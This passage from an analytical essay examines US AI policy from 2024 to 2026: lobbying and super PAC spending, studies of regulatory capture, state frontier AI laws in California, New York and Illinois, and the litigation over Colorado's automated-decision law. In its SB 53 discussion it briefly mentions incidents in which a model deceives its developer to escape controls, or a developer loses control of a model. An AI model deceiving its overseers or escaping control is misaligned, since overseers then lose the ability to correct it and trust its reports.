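A threat can also work without being carried out. After crypto groups helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, the head of the exchange Coinbase said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". A legislator who takes that seriously may never introduce a bill, and no spending against him will be recorded. Leading the Future probably hoped for the same effect when it announced Bores as its first target. Calvin argued, in an article that Encode AI reposted, that the large amount of money supporting Bores undermined the plan to intimidate other lawmakers. The threat looks weaker still after Brown won election back to the Senate in November. In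 Utah, Doug Fiefia won a Republican primary for the state senate while attacking AI money, after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

The totals are also hard to interpret because the industry is divided. Copyright owners, for example, lobby against AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and ASCAP, a songwriters' society, paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did, according to Bloomberg Government.

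Companies may also spend in response to regulation. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Oprysko that companies had lobbied on AI "in the abstract" a year earlier and were now reacting to real government action. If companies spend most when a bill is close to passing, heavy lobbying will tend to coincide with a high chance of regulation, even if the lobbying lowers that chance. Tanglis and O'Grady blame the surge in lobbyists for throttling federal regulation, but their figures cannot separate lobbying that hindered regulation from lobbying that responded to it. In the one clear test in Congress, the moratorium vote, the Senate rejected preemption.

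### Research on regulatory capture in AI

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on 17 interviews that Wei, Ezell and colleagues held with AI policy experts in early 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, but nobody then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI. The study defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. The definition excludes successful lobbying for a law that serves the public, as well as bad laws that industry did not influence.

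The experts mostly feared weak rules or no rules, rather than the barriers to competitors that Stigler emphasised. In 15 of the 17 interviews they said companies influence policy through agenda-setting, which means steering which problems policymakers discuss, and in 13 they named direct advocacy. Most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, which shows how hard it is to agree on which outcomes are against the public interest. These are the informed opinions of a small group, given before Congress had any of the 2026 bills to consider.

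*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of capture and identifies 249 cases of them in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common kind was an argument that regulation is unnecessary or stifles innovation. The study is useful as a catalogue of tactics, but many of its cases record what companies argued or attempted, and an attempt counts as capture only if it changes the policy. Arguing that a rule would stifle innovation is also a normal part of politics, and the argument is sometimes correct.

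Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) provide a stronger test in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, which studied 2,664 public comments on 40 federal notices about AI. At equal length, business comments cited fewer sources than comments from any other group except private individuals. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. These results do not fit one theory of capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, because it predicts that business comments would cite the most evidence.

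Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the theory, and note that companies can also reach officials through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Citations are also a limited measure because they cover only published sources. A company can exploit the information gap by leaving what only it knows out of its comment.

### Companies that ask for a federal law

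Gabriel Kolko and his critics disagreed over whether railroad managers wanted federal regulation or only conceded it, and there is a similar argument about AI. Carney (2026) takes a view close to Kolko's in the column *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that big companies do not need to capture the rules because they created them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) disputes the general pattern. It points out that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades, and that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from lawyers, teachers and health companies whose work AI threatens.

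Timing helps to distinguish the motives for lobbying. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, before any state had passed a frontier safety law, so it cannot have been trying to escape one. It might have wanted real oversight, or a licence that smaller rivals would struggle to get. By 2025 states were writing many AI laws, and federal preemption of state laws had become the main subject of AI lobbying. This resembles the Wabash railroad's appeal to federal authority after Illinois had regulated it.

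The best evidence of whether a company wants oversight would be its position on a federal law that leaves stronger state laws in force, such as the revised FRONTIER Act or the SAFE AI Act. Support for either would be good evidence that it does, because the company would take on new duties and still have to follow state laws. Opposition would be harder to interpret, since a company might want strict rules but not want to comply with many different versions of them.

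It would also help to know which clauses companies try to change in private, since endorsing "federal standards" in public commits a company to little. A company seeking shelter from state laws would ask to keep preemption while cutting fines, the regulator's budget or auditors' access to records. The best example so far is Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which one critic judged weak. But Anthropic has also paid for campaigning against preemption without adequate federal safeguards, which it would have had less reason to do if it only wanted relief from state laws. How far that spending counts as evidence of other motives depends largely on what safeguards the company would accept as adequate.

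A company's lobbying would reveal even more about its motives if a court struck down the state frontier laws. A company that wanted oversight would keep lobbying for a federal law, while one that wanted protection from state laws would already have it and could stop.

The evidence so far supports a limited version of the interest-group explanation. Companies and investors helped keep preemption on the agenda, which delayed the federal bills. The stronger version, in which an industry gets the law it pays for, fits poorly because Congress rejected the moratorium and has not passed a national rulebook. The delay is harder to judge because it suited companies that wanted no law, the outcome most of Wei's experts feared.

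Industry money may also have affected whether the parties divided over AI, which matters for the coalition explanation. Both networks supported Republicans and Democrats, which gave members of each party a reason to avoid making AI a partisan issue. But AI groups backed Republicans in the six competitive races they lost in November. Several members of the new Democratic majorities therefore defeated candidates backed by AI groups and owe the industry nothing for their seats.

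## State AI laws and the attempts to block them

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law or stopped the states from passing their own. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one. Colorado's law on discrimination by automated systems has become the main test of whether courts will let states regulate AI.

### California's vetoed bill and its replacement

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in the California Legislature. The final text covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm,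 such as mass deaths from a weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry against California's AI safety bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Opponents argued that it would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though it still found parts of the bill "concerning or ambiguous" (West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill*, 2024). Elon Musk, whose company xAI later sued three states over their AI laws, said that California should probably pass the bill.

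California's legislature passed SB 1047 in late August 2024, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their risk. He thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the law might give people a false sense of security. This was a fair criticism, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. He also accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. According to Legal Dive, he noted that 32 of the 50 largest AI companies were in the state, which gave him reasons both to regulate them and to avoid upsetting them.

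Newsom then asked a group of academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to study the risks of frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside assessment of developers' claims. Wiener wrote much of this into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
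|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Before training | Safety plan and shutdown capability | No duty |
| Before release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
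| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation that does harm | $1 million per violation |

The year's delay produced more concessions to the companies than new knowledge. SB 53 still selects models by computing power, and its added revenue test made it depend even more on size, so it did not answer Newsom's main objection. Most of the clauses that legislators dropped were ones the companies had fought. The academics had favoured outside assessment, and an earlier draft of SB 53 required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause before the final vote. The maximum first fine for a harmful violation involving a model that took $1 billion of computing to train also fell, from $100 million to $1 million.

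Some of the changes in SB 53 reflect learning. Its list of incidents is more precise and includes a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The academics also gave Newsom an expert reason to sign a disclosure law, but their report doesn't explain why a company should have 15 days to report an incident instead of three.

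California has since returned to some of the ideas it dropped. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that Newsom signed a law under which the state certifies independent organisations to check companies' safety claims. Newsom also told state agencies on 18 September 2026 to recommend new safety plans, which Mills expects to cover external evaluators and incidents in which a developer loses control of a model.

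### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. State senator Andrew Gounardes wrote it with assemblyman Alex Bores, whom the AI industry's largest super PAC network later targeted. As passed, the act was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

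Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and they passed the agreed changes early in 2026. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent, to $1 million and $3 million, and copied California's $500 million revenue test. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

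Illinois followed with SB 315. According to MeriTalk (2026), the bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled substantially on the California and New York laws. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other laws requires.

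| Law | In force from | Main difference | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Public safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours, new state office | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million |

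These laws have effects well beyond the three states. A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for Illinois, so the safety framework it adopts there will in practice cover the model it sells everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a de facto national standard. According to Dougherty (2026), lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market.

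California's law took effect three years and one month after ChatGPT's release and seven months before the European Commission could fine frontier developers, but it is much weaker than the European rules. None of the three state laws lets a regulator order a company to withdraw a model, and a $3 million fine is 0.01 per cent of the revenue of a company that takes in $30 billion a year.

### The executive order of December 2025

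After Congress rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, President Trump tried to achieve something similar by executive order, signing "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" on 11 December 2025.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The Constitution lets federal law override state law, but only through an act of Congress or a rule that an agency makes under one. Trump's order therefore relied on officials to put pressure on the states. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force that would sue states, and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. States on the list risked losing some federal broadband money, the same penalty that Senator Ted Cruz had tried to write into law. The order also asked federal agencies to consider rules of their own that might override state laws.

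Attorney General Pam Bondi created the Task Force on 9 January 2026. Her memorandum gave it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflicted with the president's policy (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations*, 2026).

By the end of April the Justice Department had acted against only one state AI law, Colorado's, by joining a suit that xAI had already filed. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes this as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order. The department's announcement quoted the heads of its civil rights and civil divisions but did not mention the Task Force, as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues point out in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether the Task Force had any part in the case. The Commerce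 Department had still not published its list, seven weeks after the deadline.

States kept legislating after the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within about ten days, and Illinois passed a stricter law after the Justice Department went to court against Colorado.

### Colorado's law, 2024-2026

Colorado's act of May 2024 covered automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including results that were worse for one race or sex, whether or not anyone intended them. Companies using the systems also had to assess the systems' impact and run a risk-management programme.

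According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Governor Jared Polis warned when he signed Colorado's AI act that it created a "complex compliance regime", and he soon formed a working group to revise it. Legislators tried to amend the act in 2025 but could not agree, so they postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. That same day the company, the department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, asked the court to pause the case. Weiser promised not to enforce the act for the time being.

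The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) of 27 April made this promise binding. Weiser may not start an investigation or any other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, an order blocking the law while the case continues. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request. The wording protects every company, although Cooper and colleagues describe the deal as protecting xAI. The order also covers any replacement law that Colorado passed in the same session.

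Polis signed Colorado's replacement law, SB 26-189, on 14 May, 35 days after xAI sued, so the 2024 act never took effect. The new law drops the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination. A company must instead tell people when an automated system will materially influence such a decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

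The lawsuit probably sped up this change more than it caused it. Polis's working group had been looking for a narrower law for about two years, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) describes the result as a bargain between consumer advocates and companies worried about cost. The June start date would have forced legislators to act even without the lawsuit, as the February date had in 2025. But in 2025 they only postponed the law, and by May 2026 they also faced a federal lawsuit.

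The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, which is also Weiser's deadline for adopting the rules. If he adopts them on 31 December, xAI will have until 28 January to ask for an injunction. If the judge then rules on 28 April, the state can act only on violations after 12 May. It must also usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem first, so the earliest ordinary case would come in mid-July 2027, more than three years after Polis signed the original act.

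Business groups want more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules. Weiser's office has offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this offer does not bind future decisions. That objection became stronger in November, when Jena Griswold won the election to succeed Weiser.

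Some of the Chamber's technical objections are also reasonable. The draft rules presume that a system influenced a decision whenever its output matched the outcome. Suppose a system and a human reviewer independently approve or reject applications, and each is right 90 per cent of the time. They will agree about 82 per cent of the time, because both are right in 81 cases out of 100 and both are wrong in one. The presumption would cover those 82 decisions even though the system influenced none of them. A company can rebut it with evidence of an independent review, which only the company has. Illinois put the burden of proof on its railroads in 1873 because they too held the evidence.

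### The constitutional arguments

xAI's complaint against Colorado makes four claims. It argues that the act burdens interstate commerce, violates freedom of speech, is too vague and denies equal protection of the laws. The first three could also threaten frontier safety laws.

The commerce argument rests on the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine the Supreme Court used against Illinois in *Wabash*. It became harder to win in 2023, when the Court decided *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. Pork producers had challenged a California law that banned the sale of meat from pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever the farm was. Californians eat about 13 per cent of the country's pork and almost all of it comes from other states, so the law mainly affected farmers elsewhere. The justices unanimously rejected the argument that such effects alone make a law invalid, and upheld the dismissal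 of the case by five votes to four.

That ruling helps the states, because frontier laws treat local and outside companies alike, and California's law falls most heavily on its own companies. But a court can still strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Two of the five justices in the majority thought that the pork producers had failed to show a substantial burden, and the four dissenters would have let the case go on. An AI company with better evidence of cost might win.

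The size of that burden depends on whether a company can obey every state at once. If California allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows three, a developer can satisfy both by reporting within three days. A railroad in 1886 had no such option, because a single through rate could not match two different prices fixed by two states. The three frontier laws are easier to defend because they are similar. Challengers would have a much better case if one state ordered developers to correct their models' results for racial differences and another forbade it.

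The free-speech claim is probably more dangerous for frontier laws, because these laws work mainly by making companies publish information. Courts generally allow a state to require plain factual statements from a business. But in 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, because the judges thought it forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A count of security incidents is clearly factual, but a company's account of how it judges catastrophic risk is harder to classify, and no ruling on a frontier law has yet settled the question.

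The Justice Department made only the equal-protection argument. It claimed that Colorado's act forced developers to discriminate, because a developer who feared liability for unequal results would adjust those results by race or sex. It also objected to an exemption for systems meant to increase diversity.

If a hiring tool recommends 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, its developer could even out the rates by raising women's scores, which is what the department feared. The developer might instead find that the tool penalises gaps in employment that do not predict performance, and remove that factor for everyone. The act required reasonable care, not equal results, so the department's argument is strongest where only the first remedy would work. The argument would also count against federal employment law, which has long let workers challenge practices with unequal effects.

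The argument has little bearing on frontier safety laws, because they do not regulate results by race or sex. It may no longer apply to much in Colorado either, since DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the new law eliminated the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The order had told the Task Force to argue that state laws burden interstate commerce, but the department's complaint did not make that argument.

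### How judges have ruled

xAI brought all three of the main cases, and it has not yet won a ruling against a state.

| State law | xAI's main argument | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| California, summaries of training data | Trade secrets and free speech | Judge refused an injunction on 5 March 2026; xAI appealed |
| Colorado, algorithmic discrimination | Commerce, free speech, vagueness, equal protection | No ruling; state agreed not to enforce |
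| Minnesota, AI tools that make nude images of people | Free speech | Judge refused an injunction on 4 September 2026; xAI appealed |

The California law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The criticism matters for frontier laws, which also require disclosure, because a company that wants to show harm has to give the court details it may prefer to keep secret. An appeals court could still rule differently.

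The Minnesota ruling is weaker evidence. The law imposes penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI did not challenge it until 27 July, five days before it took effect. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused the injunction mainly because of this delay and the lack of irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether the free-speech argument was likely to succeed.

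Colorado's law changed the most, although no judge has ruled on it. The attorneys general of California and Minnesota defended their states' laws, while Colorado's governor and attorney general had both criticised theirs before xAI sued. Litigation seems to have been most effective where the state's own officials did not want to keep the law as written.

### Compared with 1886

The Wabash ruling ended every state's control of interstate railroad rates at once. No court has done anything similar to state AI laws. The threat of a lawsuit has slowed some of them, but states can still pass others. The fate of the Granger laws is a closer precedent. Wisconsin repealed its Potter law a year before the Supreme Court upheld the state's power to pass it, and Colorado gave up its strictest AI rules before any court had decided whether they were lawful.

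After the Wabash ruling, supporters of regulation needed Congress to act. In 2026 the state AI laws stand, so the companies that dislike them are asking Congress for preemption. Supporters of regulation can therefore refuse a weak federal bill, which may be one reason why the federal bills of December 2026 leave stronger state laws in force. If the Supreme Court struck down the frontier laws, supporters would need Congress again, and it might well pass a weaker law sooner.

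### A delay or a head start

Dividing power between the states and the federal government has so far sped up oversight of frontier AI. The only enforceable American law on frontier AI is a state law, and two more states will have their own in January 2027. The states have also given Congress a model, and the federal draft of June 2026 used the same revenue test and incident-reporting deadlines as SB 53. With only one legislature, the country would have had neither the law nor the model unless that legislature had moved faster than Congress did.

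State laws have also slowed federal legislation, because disagreement over preempting them has held up the federal bills. It is hard to say how much they have slowed it, because Congress passed no frontier AI law in 2023 or 2024 either, when the states had none.

Constitutional limits therefore explain little about the frontier laws and only slightly more about Colorado. The federal court order may postpone enforcement there by several months in 2027, but the state had already postponed its act before anyone sued. The knowledge explanation appears to fit California's veto, since Newsom asked for better evidence and got it. It fits the new text less well, because the largest changes contradicted or went beyond the academics' advice.

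Organised interests account for more of the outcome. In California, New York and Colorado, the legislature passed a strict law and the governor, presented with the same arguments from industry, then pressed for a weaker one. Illinois is a partial exception because its governor signed the strictest of the frontier laws, though California and New York had already settled most of the terms by then. Companies did not get everything they wanted, since many would have preferred no state laws at all.

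The coalition explanation also helps explain why state laws were easier to pass. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all four states, so supporters did not need a majority that crossed party lines, whereas in Congress they did. But the issue had not become partisan in those legislatures. The Illinois House passed its bill with no votes against, and Colorado's rewrite had broad bipartisan support.
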